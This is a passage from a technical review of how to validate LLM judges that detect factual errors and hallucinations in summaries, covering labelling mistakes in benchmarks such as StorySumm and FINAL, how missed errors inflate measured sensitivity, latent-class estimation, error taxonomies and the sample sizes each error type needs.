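Subbiah and colleagues first compared groups of labellers. Four people from each of two online marketplaces judged every summary, and a summary passed if at least three of the four accepted it. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which offers small tasks to anyone, passed 97% of the summaries, while freelancers from Upwork passed 64%. Subbiah and colleagues report passing 45% themselves. (This may be a mistake, because their tables show errors in 45% of the summaries and a pass rate of 55%.)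 A judge that passed every summary would have agreed with 97% of the MTurk labels.

They dropped MTurk and labelled all 96 summaries by three protocols:

1. Three Upwork workers marked each sentence as faithful or unfaithful and explained every error. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them marked the same sentence.
2. Three of the researchers labelled whole summaries separately, then discussed every disagreement until they settled it.
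3. GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary. Three new Upwork workers responded to each suggestion and then labelled the summary.

The second protocol found errors in 19 summaries that the sentence-level workers had passed, even though most researchers would have accepted the workers' agreement as proof of good labels. Their Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.85. The three researchers all agreed on only 46% of the summaries before discussion, and even afterwards they had missed 11 of the 35 faulty summaries that the workers had found.

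Subbiah and colleagues then merged the three sets of labels. They accepted every error from the first two protocols, but checked those from the third and kept only the real ones. The share of faithful summaries fell from 63.5% on the sentence-level labels to 37.5% on the merged labels, which means 60 summaries had errors. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Protocol | Summaries flagged | Really faulty | Share of the 60 found | Found by no other protocol |
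| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 58% | 2 |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 43 | 72% | 4 |
| Workers with GPT-4's suggestions | 65 | 50 | 83% | 6 |

Even these shares are probably too high, since a summary still counts as faithful if its errors went unnoticed under all three protocols. The missed errors tend to be small. In one story, a man turns the protagonist down and his husband insults her, but the summary says the same man did both. Only the workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions caught this error.

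Errors may also be getting harder to see as models improve. Among the summaries that the sentence-level workers flagged, all three workers spotted the error in 9 of the 15 written by older models, but in only 5 of the 20 written by newer ones. This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the two groups of models summarised different stories. Even the newer models date from early 2024 or before.

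The choice of labels changed the conclusion about judges. In the best automatic method, ChatGPT split each summary into claims and GPT-4 checked them. When scored against the sentence-level labels, this method had a balanced accuracy of 67% and the researchers' own labels had 69%, so the method looked almost as good as experts. Against the merged labels, the method scored 65% and the researchers scored 86%.

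Part of that 20-point gap arises because the merged labels include everything the researchers flagged, so none of their flags can count as a false alarm. If the four summaries that only the researchers flagged were counted as faithful instead, their balanced accuracy would be about 80% and the judge's would be at most 69%, leaving a gap of at least ten points.

### What relabelling has found in older benchmarks

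Stories are unusually hard to summarise, but labellers also miss many errors in news summaries. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINAL, a benchmark built from 1,650 summaries in an older dataset. That dataset's labellers had marked 1,150 of the summaries as inconsistent with the source and 500 as consistent. The researchers first turned the old explanations into a separate plain-language description of each error, making corrections as they went. They then had a language model propose further errors, telling it to propose too many rather than too few, and checked each proposal by hand.

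Of the 500 summaries labelled consistent, 128 contained errors. The researchers could not decide about 181 summaries overall and removed them. After these changes, only 284 of the 500 were still labelled consistent. The total number of errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so nearly a quarter of the errors in the final set had been missed in a first round of expert correction. A second person labelled 150 examples and agreed with the first 88% of the time (a kappa of 0.73), so some of the added errors are open to dispute.

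An earlier paper, *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023), found a similar result. It examined 101 news summaries that the AggreFact benchmark labels as consistent but GPT-4 had flagged. GPT-4's explanation pointed to a real error in 80 of them, so about four in five of its apparent false alarms were correct.

Two later projects rechecked labels across many benchmarks. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) sampled 160 examples from each of four datasets in TRUE, the collection of human-labelled texts described earlier. Four language models labelled the examples. Where their combined verdict differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing the verdict or the label. Between 6% and 21% of the original labels were found to be wrong, depending on the dataset. When the models were more than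 95% confident in a verdict that contradicted the label, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

Correcting the labels changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 rose from third to first, and its area under the ROC curve increased from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa-v3, a small model, fell from second to eighth. It had been trained on other examples from the same datasets, so it had probably learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

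Some of GPT-4's gain is an artefact of the method. Nahum and colleagues rechecked only the labels that differed from the output of four models, including GPT-4, so a label could change only to match the models. If both the models and the original labellers had missed an error, the text stayed labelled as correct. But GPT-4o, which was not among the four, also rose from 0.81 to 0.91, so being in the group can't explain all of the gain, though two models from the same company may well make similar mistakes.

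Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, did the same with 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. They used language models to flag 344 suspicious examples, then inspected those by hand. They judged 117 to be mislabelled and 159 to be ambiguous, together about 16% of the collection. The models were wrong about the other 68. After they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, dropped from second to fifth place out of nine. Seo and colleagues warn against applying the 16% to the original benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the examples. The figure is also a minimum for their own collection, since nobody inspected the 1,405 examples the models didn't flag.

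On the 159 ambiguous examples, every model scored far below chance. OpenAI's o1 had a macro-F1 of 9, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B had 14. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks follow different conventions for unclear cases. A simpler explanation is that examples entered this set only if a strong model had disagreed with their labels, so other strong models were bound to disagree with most of those labels too.

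Labellers also make the opposite mistake and mark correct statements as errors. The counts that Seo and colleagues publish imply that at least 69 of the 117 wrong labels were false alarms like these. Programs that label answers by comparing them with a reference text can also tend to make this mistake. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) checked such labels on 900 question-and-answer pairs and found that those based on strict faithfulness to a reference mostly err by marking factually correct answers as hallucinations.

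### Smaller units, better guidelines and agreement

Researchers usually try to improve labels by raising the agreement between labellers, for example by asking about smaller pieces of text. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of scoring 120 long summaries for faithfulness on a scale of 100. The average standard deviation of the scores was 14.0 points when labellers rated a whole summary, and 7.8 when they judged each clause separately and the researchers averaged the verdicts. The drop was largest for summaries of science-fiction stories, from 18.5 to 6.8, although the whole-summary ratings for those stories came from an earlier project with different labellers.

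A smaller spread in ratings does not mean that labellers find more errors. An average over many clauses varies less than a single rating, even if the labellers are just as careless with each clause. Labellers can also agree because they all miss the same error. The sentence-level protocol in StorySumm followed the advice in *LongEval* and got a kappa of 0.85, but found errors in only 35 of the 60 faulty summaries.

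Another advantage of smaller units is that labellers have to say where the error is, so a second person can check it. However, labelling them takes longer. Krishna and colleagues showed that labelling a random half of the clauses ranks summaries in nearly the same order as labelling all of them (a rank correlation of 0.89). But labelling only half is no use for finding rare errors, because if a summary has one faulty clause, the sample will miss it half the time.

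Training reduces labelling errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) gave 18 labellers two rounds of training and feedback on checking answers against source texts, some of them very long. Afterwards, a single labeller was right about 77% of the time, and even two labellers who agreed were right only 89% of the time.

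Written guidelines matter most when the claims are interpretations. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) studied claims about customer-service calls, such as "the customer chose the plan for specific dentist coverage". Customers rarely state their reasons outright, and two labellers without instructions had a kappa of only 0.28. The researchers then wrote a four-step guideline. Labellers look for (1) an explicit mention of each concrete thing in the claim, (2) evidence for each descriptive word, (3) evidence for each feeling or choice, and (4) evidence that these are related as the claim says. They label a claim not factual if it fails any step. With this guideline, kappa rose to 0.58.

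It reached 0.82 only after the team removed the claims on which reasonable people could differ, such as whether a customer who says "I'm concerned" is frustrated. That left 410 claims, 65 of them not factual. The first increase came from better labelling and the second from an easier set of claims. Removing undecidable claims is sensible, because no verdict on them can be right or wrong, but the judge will still receive them in use. A validation report should therefore include the number of claims the researchers removed and how often the judge flags them. In FINAL, about 11% of claims were undecidable, several times the error rate of a good current model.

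### What missed errors do to a validation

Suppose 1,000 claims contain 20 errors, ten obvious and ten subtle. Human labellers catch all the obvious errors and three of the subtle ones. The judge catches all the obvious errors and two of the subtle ones, so its true sensitivity is 12/20, or 60%.

The validation can't show this, because the labels contain only 13 errors. If the judge is as likely to catch a subtle error that the labellers noticed as one that they missed, it will catch on average 0.6 of the three they noticed, and its measured sensitivity will be 10.6 / 13, or about 82%. If it catches none of those three, its measured sensitivity will be 77%. If both of the subtle errors it catches are among the three, it will be 92%. A judge's measured sensitivity is therefore higher when it tends to miss the same errors as the labellers.

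In general, the measured sensitivity is an average of the judge's success on each kind of error, weighted by how often people notice that kind:

measured sensitivity = [(1 − *s*) *h*ₑ *j*ₑ + *s* *h*ₛ *j*ₛ] / [(1 − *s*) *h*ₑ + *s* *h*ₛ].

Here *s* is the share of errors that are subtle, *h*ₑ and *h*ₛ are the shares of evident and subtle errors that people catch, and *j*ₑ and *j*ₛ are the same for the judge. The formula assumes that people and judge succeed independently within each kind. With the rates in the example, it gives these results:

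| Share of errors that are subtle | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 80% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% | 82% |
| 75% | 40% | 62% |

Collecting more labels of the same quality narrows the confidence interval but doesn't correct the estimate. With 10,000 claims and 200 errors, the labellers would find 130 errors, and the judge would catch about 106 of those. The 95% interval for the judge's recall would run from 74% to 87%, well above the true 60%.

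Missed errors also make estimates of a model's error rate too low. The labellers in the example find errors in 1.3% of the claims, when the true rate is 2%. Rogan–Gladen and prediction-powered inference both correct the judge's flagged rate towards what the labellers would have found, so they also give about 1.3%. A newer model that makes as many errors, but subtler ones, will again seem to have improved, this time even if people label its own output.

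When errors are rare, even a few correct claims wrongly labelled as errors can greatly lower the judge's measured sensitivity. If the labellers mark 1% of the 980 correct claims as errors, they add about ten false errors to the 13 real ones they caught. The judge will pass nearly all of these ten, so its measured sensitivity will drop from 82% to just under 50%. As with the enriched sample, a second expert can correct these labels by reviewing only the 23 marked claims, but finding the missed errors would require rechecking the other 977.

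Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested how the type of labelling mistake affects a judge's score by corrupting 15% of their test labels in different ways and rescoring the same judges. A simple language-model judge had an F1 of 0.69 on the clean labels. When they flipped labels at random, its F1 fell to 0.61. When they copied the mistakes of labellers who had disagreed with the final label, it fell only slightly, to between 0.65 and 0.68, probably because people and the judge make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

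They also tried labels written by a language model, which agreed with the human labels only 75% of the time. Against these labels, a version of the judge with three worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.93, but its true F1 was 0.69. The judge and the labelling model had nearly the same instructions, so they shared most of their mistakes, and the validation counted each shared mistake as a correct judgment.

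### When a judge is right and the labels are wrong

A judge that detects more errors than the labellers can score lower against their labels than a worse judge. For example, two judges might assess the same 20 errors, of which the labellers found 13, without flagging any correct claims. Judge A detects all 20 errors, while Judge B detects only the ten evident ones.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
| --- | --- | --- |
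| True F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Labelled errors caught | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Apparent false alarms | 7 | 0 |
| Measured F1 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Judge A is perfect, but a developer who compares the judges by F1 would choose judge B. Judge A would still score higher on balanced accuracy, because seven false alarms among 987 supposedly correct claims barely lower its specificity.

The GPT-4 judge in StorySumm flagged 45 summaries. Under the sentence-level labels, 21 of these flags were false alarms, but under the merged labels only ten were, so the judge had been right about 11 of the summaries first counted as false alarms. Its sensitivity also fell from 69% to 58%, because the merged labels included many errors that it had missed. The two changes nearly cancelled, so its balanced accuracy moved by only two points.

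Rechecking every claim that the judge flagged and the labellers passed gives a better estimate of precision, and it corrects the result for judge A. But it adds to the labels only errors that the judge caught. For the judge with a true sensitivity of 60%, the recheck raises the number of labelled errors from 13 to 14.4 on average, of which the judge caught 12. Its measured sensitivity rises from 82% to 83%, slightly further from the truth. To find out what the judge misses, a developer also has to recheck claims that the judge passed.

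### Letting a model suggest errors

Because labellers miss so many errors, many researchers now show them a model's suggestions. This helps them find more errors. In StorySumm it was the most sensitive of the three protocols, and in FINAL it found over 500 errors that were missing from labels experts had already corrected.

Showing labellers GPT-4's suggestions also leads them to flag some faithful summaries. In StorySumm, the workers who saw suggestions flagged 36 summaries that the sentence-level workers had passed, and 15 of these turned out to be faithful. One of the 15 describes a girl as a victim of a curse, which in the story was aimed at her father. GPT-4 objected to this description and the workers agreed, although the girl says in the story that she was cursed to this life.

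In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report a preregistered experiment on how a language model's suggestions affect human labelling. The 410 crowdworkers assigned themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism", to quotes from conversations about vaccination and city life, and only some saw suggested labels. Without suggestions, the majority's choices included 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, they included between 81% and 87%. Workers who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident.

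Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of labels to evaluate GPT-4 itself. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the labels people made alone and 0.79 against those they made with its help. The effect is probably smaller for factual errors, because checking facts is less subjective than assigning themes and a labeller who can look up the source has firmer grounds for rejecting a bad suggestion. But the StorySumm results suggest that it is far from zero.

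Labellers can limit how much a model's proposals steer them by judging each item on their own before seeing those proposals. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts reveal about their speakers, used this method, and the model's proposals still included cases that people had overlooked. Keeping both verdicts also shows how many errors the labellers would have missed without help.

The choice of model that suggests errors also matters. If the judge under test makes the suggestions, the labels gain only errors that it can already find, and its measured sensitivity is the 83% above. Suppose instead that an unrelated model suggests six of the ten subtle errors and people confirm them all. Allowing for overlap with the three that the labellers found alone, the labels then contain about 17 errors. The judge catches 11.4 of them, so its measured sensitivity is about 67%, much closer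 to the true 60%.

Unrelated models are hard to find, though. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that the verdicts of nine language-model judges carried as much information as those of about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while the expected number would have been less than one if their mistakes had been independent. A developer who collects suggestions from nine models will therefore still miss many errors that are hard for all of them to detect.

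Adding more labellers has a similar limit, which depends on how the developer combines their labels. If each of three labellers independently has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle error, a majority vote catches only 22% of them, fewer than one labeller alone. Counting a claim as an error when anyone marks it catches 66%. But if each labeller also marks 1% of the correct claims, this rule produces about 29 false errors in 1,000 claims, which is more than the number of real errors. The rule therefore works only if someone reviews every marked claim again, which is roughly how Subbiah and colleagues merged their labels.

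### Estimating accuracy without a correct answer

Statisticians have long tried to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests without knowing the truth for any item. Their methods treat the truth as a hidden, or latent, class and infer it from how the tests agree. In principle, these methods could correct a validation for the labellers' mistakes by treating the labellers as another imperfect test.

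Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to do this with two tests and two populations. For labellers (1) and a judge (2), the share of claims that both flag is

*x* Se₁ Se₂ + (1 − *x*)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂),

where *x* is the error rate. Similar equations give the shares that only the labellers flag and that only the judge flags. One population supplies three equations but has five unknowns, the error rate and the two sensitivities and specificities. A second population with a different error rate adds three equations and only one new unknown, so six equations determine six unknowns. A developer could use claims from easy prompts as one population and claims from hard prompts as the other. However, the method requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both, and hard prompts probably lead to errors of a different kind.

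Dawid and Skene's 1979 method needs only one population but at least three labellers. It starts with provisional correct labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each labeller's error rates against them. It then recalculates which labels are probably correct, giving more weight to the reliable labellers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Both methods assume conditional independence, which means that, given whether a claim is true, one labeller's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Subtle errors violate this assumption because when one labeller misses such an error, others are likely to miss it too.

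In the example, if a second review has removed all false flags, the labellers caught 13 errors and the judge caught 12, with 10.6 in common. Under independence, the labellers' sensitivity is the share of the judge's errors that they also caught, 10.6 / 12, or 88%. The judge's sensitivity is likewise 10.6 / 13, or 82%, and the estimated number of errors is 13 × 12 / 10.6, or about 15. There are actually 20 errors, and the true sensitivities are 65% for the labellers and 60% for the judge. The correction gives the judge the same 82% as the uncorrected validation, because an error that both the labellers and the judge miss looks the same as a correct claim.

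The same calculation for StorySumm uses the 35 faulty summaries that the sentence-level workers found, the 43 that the researchers found, and the 24 that both found. It gives an estimate of 63 faulty summaries. The merged labels already contain 60. If people tend to overlook the same errors, the real number is higher than 63.

Dawid and Skene's method can also rate the most careful labeller as unreliable. This may happen when one of three people notices subtle errors that the other two miss, because the majority vote treats these as false alarms. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues used the method to remove low-performing labellers before their second round. It may well have removed careless labellers, but it can't distinguish them from those who noticed more errors than the others.

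Using language models as the additional labellers makes the dependence worse, because they share training data and methods. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested the simplest case, where one model rates the same item repeatedly. The ratings were not independent for any model or prompt in the study. On a balanced set of items, ten ratings carried as much information as one or two independent ones, and a latent-class model that ignored this underestimated the error rates and gave intervals that were too narrow. Adding a parameter for the correlation brought the intervals close to their intended coverage, but this accounts for correlation among one model's repeated ratings, not for errors that both people and models miss.

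*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption and gives a range instead of a single estimate. In the example, the labellers and the judge together found 14.4 errors, so there are at least that many, and the judge's sensitivity is at most 12 / 14.4, or 83%. Their labels don't set a useful lower limit. To get one, the developer needs someone to examine a random sample of the claims that both the labellers and the judge passed, with more time or better evidence than the first labellers had.

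## Which kinds of error the labels must cover

Errors differ in type as well as in subtlety. A summary can give a wrong date, add a true detail that isn't in the source, or join two facts in the wrong order, and a judge can be good at catching one of these errors and bad at catching another. If almost all the labelled errors are wrong dates, a sensitivity of 90% doesn't show that the judge can catch the other two types. Several research groups have sorted errors into types, but they disagree about which differences matter.

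### What the main taxonomies separate

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorts errors in news summaries by which part of the text is wrong. It illustrates the types with a short article about vaccines. In the article, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, after scientists have sequenced the virus's DNA, identified possible vaccines and run successful trials, and scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year, although trials have started.

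| Type | Example of an error in a summary |
| --- | --- |
| Predicate (the verb or relation) | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine |
| Circumstance (time, place or manner) | The approval came in 2014 |
| Coreference | "They say", with nobody for "they" to refer to |
| Discourse link | The trials came before the DNA sequencing |
| Out of article | China has started COVID-19 vaccine trials |
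| Grammar | A sentence too garbled to check |

The seven types cover about 99% of the errors found, but the types overlap. For example, one summary names the wrong COVID-19 vaccine when it reports an approval. This is an entity error, but a labeller could just as well call it "out of article" because the article mentions no such approval.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors into four types, across nearly 18,000 responses that language models wrote from supplied documents. An error either conflicts with the source or introduces baseless information, and is either evident or subtle. Evident conflicts include wrong numbers and misspelled names. A subtle conflict changes the meaning through word choice, such as writing "accused" where the source has "questioned". An invented quotation would be evident baseless information, and a guess about how the speaker felt would be subtle.

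Niu and colleagues' example of an evident conflict is easy to miss. The source recommends 3D ultrasound scans between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The response recommends weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Both numbers are in the source, but the response attaches them to the wrong claim. Niu and colleagues also describe evident errors as the more severe ones, so a single label has to express both how noticeable an error is and how much it matters, even though an error such as a wrong drug dose can be both hard to notice and dangerous.

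Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, sorted errors by whether a reader would object to them:

- Unwanted errors contradict the passage or add something that is neither in it nor true, such as the wrong country for an event.
- Benign errors add something that the passage doesn't support but that a reader would accept, such as the fact that Paris is in France.
- Questionable cases are ones that some people would call errors and others would not, such as "huge" for "large".

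These categories overlap too. If a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odorless contradicts the passage but agrees with common knowledge, so it could be labelled unwanted or benign. Bao and colleagues rank questionable cases as worse than benign errors and better than unwanted ones. But "questionable" means the labellers were unsure, and such a case may turn out to be harmless or serious.

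OpenAI's grading classifies errors only by severity, as major or minor. A wrong dose would presumably be major, and a publication date off by a year would usually be minor. A judge that reports the share of responses with a major error can go wrong by missing the error or misjudging its severity.

### How well labellers agree on types

In FRANK, three crowd workers labelled each of 4,942 sentences after completing a tutorial and scoring at least 85% on a qualification test. Their kappa was 0.58 on whether a sentence contained an error. On the sentences that all three marked as wrong, their kappa for the type of error was only 0.39, and 74% of the labels matched the majority.

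FaithBench's labellers were mostly specialists, and their agreement also fell as categories were added. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.75 for telling unwanted errors from fully consistent summaries, 0.68 when benign errors counted as consistent, and 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third class. Before the labellers discussed their disagreements, alpha was as low as zero in places.

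When labellers confuse types of error, they hide differences in the judge's sensitivity to each type. Suppose two types are equally common, the judge catches 90% of one and 40% of the other, and labellers put a quarter of each type in the other category. The measured sensitivities are then 77.5% and 52.5%, a gap of 25 percentage points instead of 50.

Language models may not be reliable enough to do the sorting instead. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) told several models that a response contained an error and asked whether it conflicted with the user's input, the earlier conversation or the facts. The best model had an average F1 of about 0.70, and the worst 0.17. Newer and larger models probably do better, but a developer should check a sample by hand before relying on them.

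### How common each type is

The mix of error types depends on the task. In FRANK's three-sentence summaries, entity and coreference errors were the most common. In its one-sentence summaries, the most common were out-of-article and entity errors, and there were no discourse errors because a single sentence has no other sentence to link to. *FRSUM* (2022), which reused the FRANK types, merged coreference, discourse-link and grammar errors into "other" because they seldom appeared. In RAGTruth, baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions, and evident errors made up much of both groups.

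The mix also differs between models on the same task. In FaithBench, the worst error was benign in 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries but in only 8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only unwanted errors counted and joint seventh when all three categories did, while GPT-3.5 Turbo moved from second to first. (FaithBench consists of passages whose summaries divided automatic detectors, so these shares don't describe ordinary summaries.)

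### How sensitivity varies by type

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini as a judge on an expanded version of FaithBench. The model received human labels for nine summaries of an article before assessing the tenth.

| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 (81%) |
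| Questionable | 67 | 38 (57%) |
| Benign | 84 | 34 (40%) |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 (13%) |

Tamber and colleagues calculate their main scores from only the unwanted and consistent summaries, which gives a sensitivity of 81%. If questionable and benign cases also count as errors, the same verdicts have a sensitivity of 72%.

Most benign errors are true statements that the source doesn't support, and other experiments confirm that language models often miss them. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) added short descriptions to correct summaries. Some descriptions were true (Belfast is a city in the United Kingdom) and some were false (Belfast is a city in America). The judge had to decide whether each summary contained a true addition, a false one or none. GPT-4o correctly classified 95% of the summaries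 with false additions but only 41% of those with true ones.

Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered the figure for true additions to 22%. Qi and colleagues examined 30 of the resulting mistakes. In 63% of them, GPT-4o judged the summary error-free, and in most of the others it identified the addition but classified it as false. A yes-or-no judge that reasoned the same way would therefore have missed about half of the true additions (63% of the 78% that GPT-4o got wrong).

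Larger models were not reliably better. The 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 classified 41% of the true additions correctly, and the 72-billion version classified 18% correctly. Having the larger model look for each claim in the source before looking in other material raised its accuracy on these additions to 48%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered summaries from 76% to 52%.

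The judge's own knowledge seems to cause these missed errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 missed errors from each of four language models, and for every model the largest group was correct information absent from the source. In one example, the source mentions that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu. When people replaced such details with false ones, such as the name of another asteroid, the models caught 88% of them. Some of this improvement may be chance, since the test used only errors the models had missed before, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a high figure.

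Small changes to otherwise copied text cause a different problem, because nearly every word of the summary still matches the source. For example, a summary may state that a spacecraft "will return" its samples when it has already returned them, or call the research groundbreaking when the source used that word for the mission.

Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, built a small detector that hides each word of a response and tries to recover it from the source. If nothing in the source fits well, the detector marks the word as an error. In a manual check of 700 words from RAGTruth, it caught 59 of the 71 words with baseless information (83%, 95% interval 73–90%) but only 9 of the 41 that conflicted with the source (22%, 95% interval 12–37%). The intervals are somewhat too narrow because several words came from the same text, but the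 gap is much too large for that to explain. The detector probably misses a wrong number because the source has a similar number in a similar place.

GPT-4o therefore had trouble with true additions, while Yamada and Arase's detector caught most additions but few conflicts. FactCC, an older detector trained on planted errors, was the best of the methods Pagnoni and colleagues tested at detecting predicate, entity and circumstance errors, but its scores barely correlated with coreference and discourse-link errors. A developer can't tell in advance which types of error a new judge will miss, so the labels need to cover all the common ones.

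### When the mix of types changes

Overall sensitivity is the average of the judge's sensitivity to each error type, weighted by that type's share of all errors, so it changes when the mix of errors changes. The numbers below are invented.

| Type of error | Judge's sensitivity | Share of old model's errors | Share of new model's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False additions | 90% | 60% | 20% |
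| Small changes to copied text | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| True but unsupported additions | 40% | 10% | 40% |

The same judge catches 76% of the old model's errors and 58% of the new model's. An improved judge can therefore look worse than its predecessor. If a new version of the judge catches five percentage points more of every error type but the developer tests it only on the new model, its sensitivity is 63%, below the 76% recorded for the old judge on the old model.

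Pagnoni and colleagues found such a shift in newer summarisers, which were pretrained on large amounts of text. These made fewer errors within a statement but still handled the links between statements poorly, so linking errors made up a larger share of those that remained. Several automatic detectors also did worse on the newer systems' three-sentence summaries. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, which introduced the AggreFact benchmark, grouped labels from nine datasets by the model that wrote the summaries and found that detectors' performance varied significantly between these groups. Partly for this reason, Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, treat a detector's score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together.

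The effect can also be modest. If all three categories count as errors, applying o3-mini's sensitivities from the table above to each model's mix of errors in FaithBench gives an estimated overall sensitivity of about 72% on GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries and 67% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

A developer who knows the judge's sensitivity for each type of error can correct for a shift in the mix of types. Suppose the new model makes 1,000 errors. The judge catches 180 false additions, 240 small changes and 160 true additions, and people sort these by type. Dividing each count by the judge's sensitivity for that type gives 200, 400 and 400, which add up to 1,000. Dividing all 580 by the old overall sensitivity of 76% gives only 763.

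The correction assumes that the judge's sensitivity to each type of error is the same on both models. It is least precise for the types the judge catches least often. If the 40% sensitivity for true additions came from catching 25 of 62 labelled errors, its 95% interval runs from 29% to 53%, so the estimated number of true additions could be anywhere from about 300 to 550.

### How many labels each type needs

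Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within ten points takes 62 errors, so measuring it separately for six types of error takes 372. If all six are equally common and 2% of claims contain an error, a random sample needs about 18,600 claims. The types are rarely equally common, so the sample usually has to be larger to include 62 errors of the rarest type.

| Rarest type's share of errors | Random claims needed to find 62 of that type |
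| --- | --- |
| 1 in 6 | 18,600 |
| 10% | 31,000 |
| 5% | 62,000 |
| 1% | 310,000 |

Checking 62,000 claims would take more than 5,000 hours at the pace of the students who checked claims for HalluHard. This assumes that the judge catches 80% of the errors of each type. If it catches only about half, the same precision requires 97 errors of each type, or 582 for six types. Comparing types requires still more errors, because with 62 of each, the difference between sensitivities of 80% and 60% has a margin of error of about 16 points.

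Merging rare error types, as *FRSUM* did, reduces the labelling needed. A type that accounts for 5% of errors can change overall sensitivity by at most five percentage points, so merging it with another usually does little harm as long as the mix of error types stays the same. Merging is riskier if the rare type is serious, such as wrong doses, or likely to become more common in the next model. A developer can find more errors of that type with a targeted search or plant some, but then has to weight them by how often the type occurs naturally.

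### What a taxonomy for validation needs

Validating a judge requires fewer types of error than studying how language models go wrong. Four are probably enough for a judge of grounded factuality: altered details, wrong connections between facts, false additions, and true but unsupported additions. For a judge that checks truth about the world, the last type is not an error, so flagging it is a false alarm. RAGTruth's labellers added an extra tag to statements that were absent from the source but might be true, so a developer can choose whether to count them as errors.

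Separate labels should record how noticeable an error is and how much harm it could do. Four kinds of error, two levels of noticeability and two of severity make 16 combinations, so reporting sensitivity for every combination would take 992 errors at 62 each. If the developer instead reports sensitivity separately by kind, by noticeability and by severity, each error counts in all three breakdowns, and 248 errors could be enough, provided each category has at least 62.

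It is better to measure how noticeable an error is than to estimate it, because someone who already knows about the error can't easily tell how many readers would overlook it. To measure this, two or three people can label each text independently, and the developer can record which of them found each error. Severity depends on what the text is for, so the developer has to define it in advance, for example by whether the error would change what a reader does.

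Some taxonomies sort errors by how the model behaves when asked again. *DECK* (2026) classifies them by whether the model repeats the wrong answer and, separately, by how much probability it assigns to the words. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that rewording the question can correct from those that no rewording corrects, and finds that detectors struggle with the second kind, a weakness that an overall score hides. Labellers can't assign these types from the text alone, because someone has to rerun the model. Rerunning it is worthwhile for a detector that looks for disagreement between several answers to the same question, since that detector will miss an error the model makes every time.

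Ambiguous cases need a label of their own, outside the scale of severity, so that the developer can calculate sensitivity with and without them.

Labellers also need an order in which to apply the types, because many errors fit more than one. For grounded factuality, the order could be:

1. If changing one name, number or phrase to match the source would make the statement correct, label it an altered detail.
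2. If every part of the statement is in the source but the parts don't belong together, label it a wrong connection.
3. Otherwise, label it an addition, look it up, and record whether it is true, false or impossible to establish.

Under these rules, both the COVID-19 vaccine approval and the ultrasound advice count as altered details. Rules alone may not be enough to make labels consistent, since FRANK's trained workers agreed poorly on error types. A pilot with two labellers would show which types they confuse, and the developer could merge those types before paying for the main set.

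### Describing errors in words

For their benchmark's labels, Peisakhovsky and colleagues had people describe each error in a sentence instead of assigning it to a fixed category. In one of their examples, the electronics company Philips sells over 250,000 units on Amazon, and the police investigate it for a month and let it continue. According to the summary, Amazon was investigated and ordered to close after record sales. The summary has three errors: the wrong company, the wrong outcome, and a sales record that the source doesn't mention.

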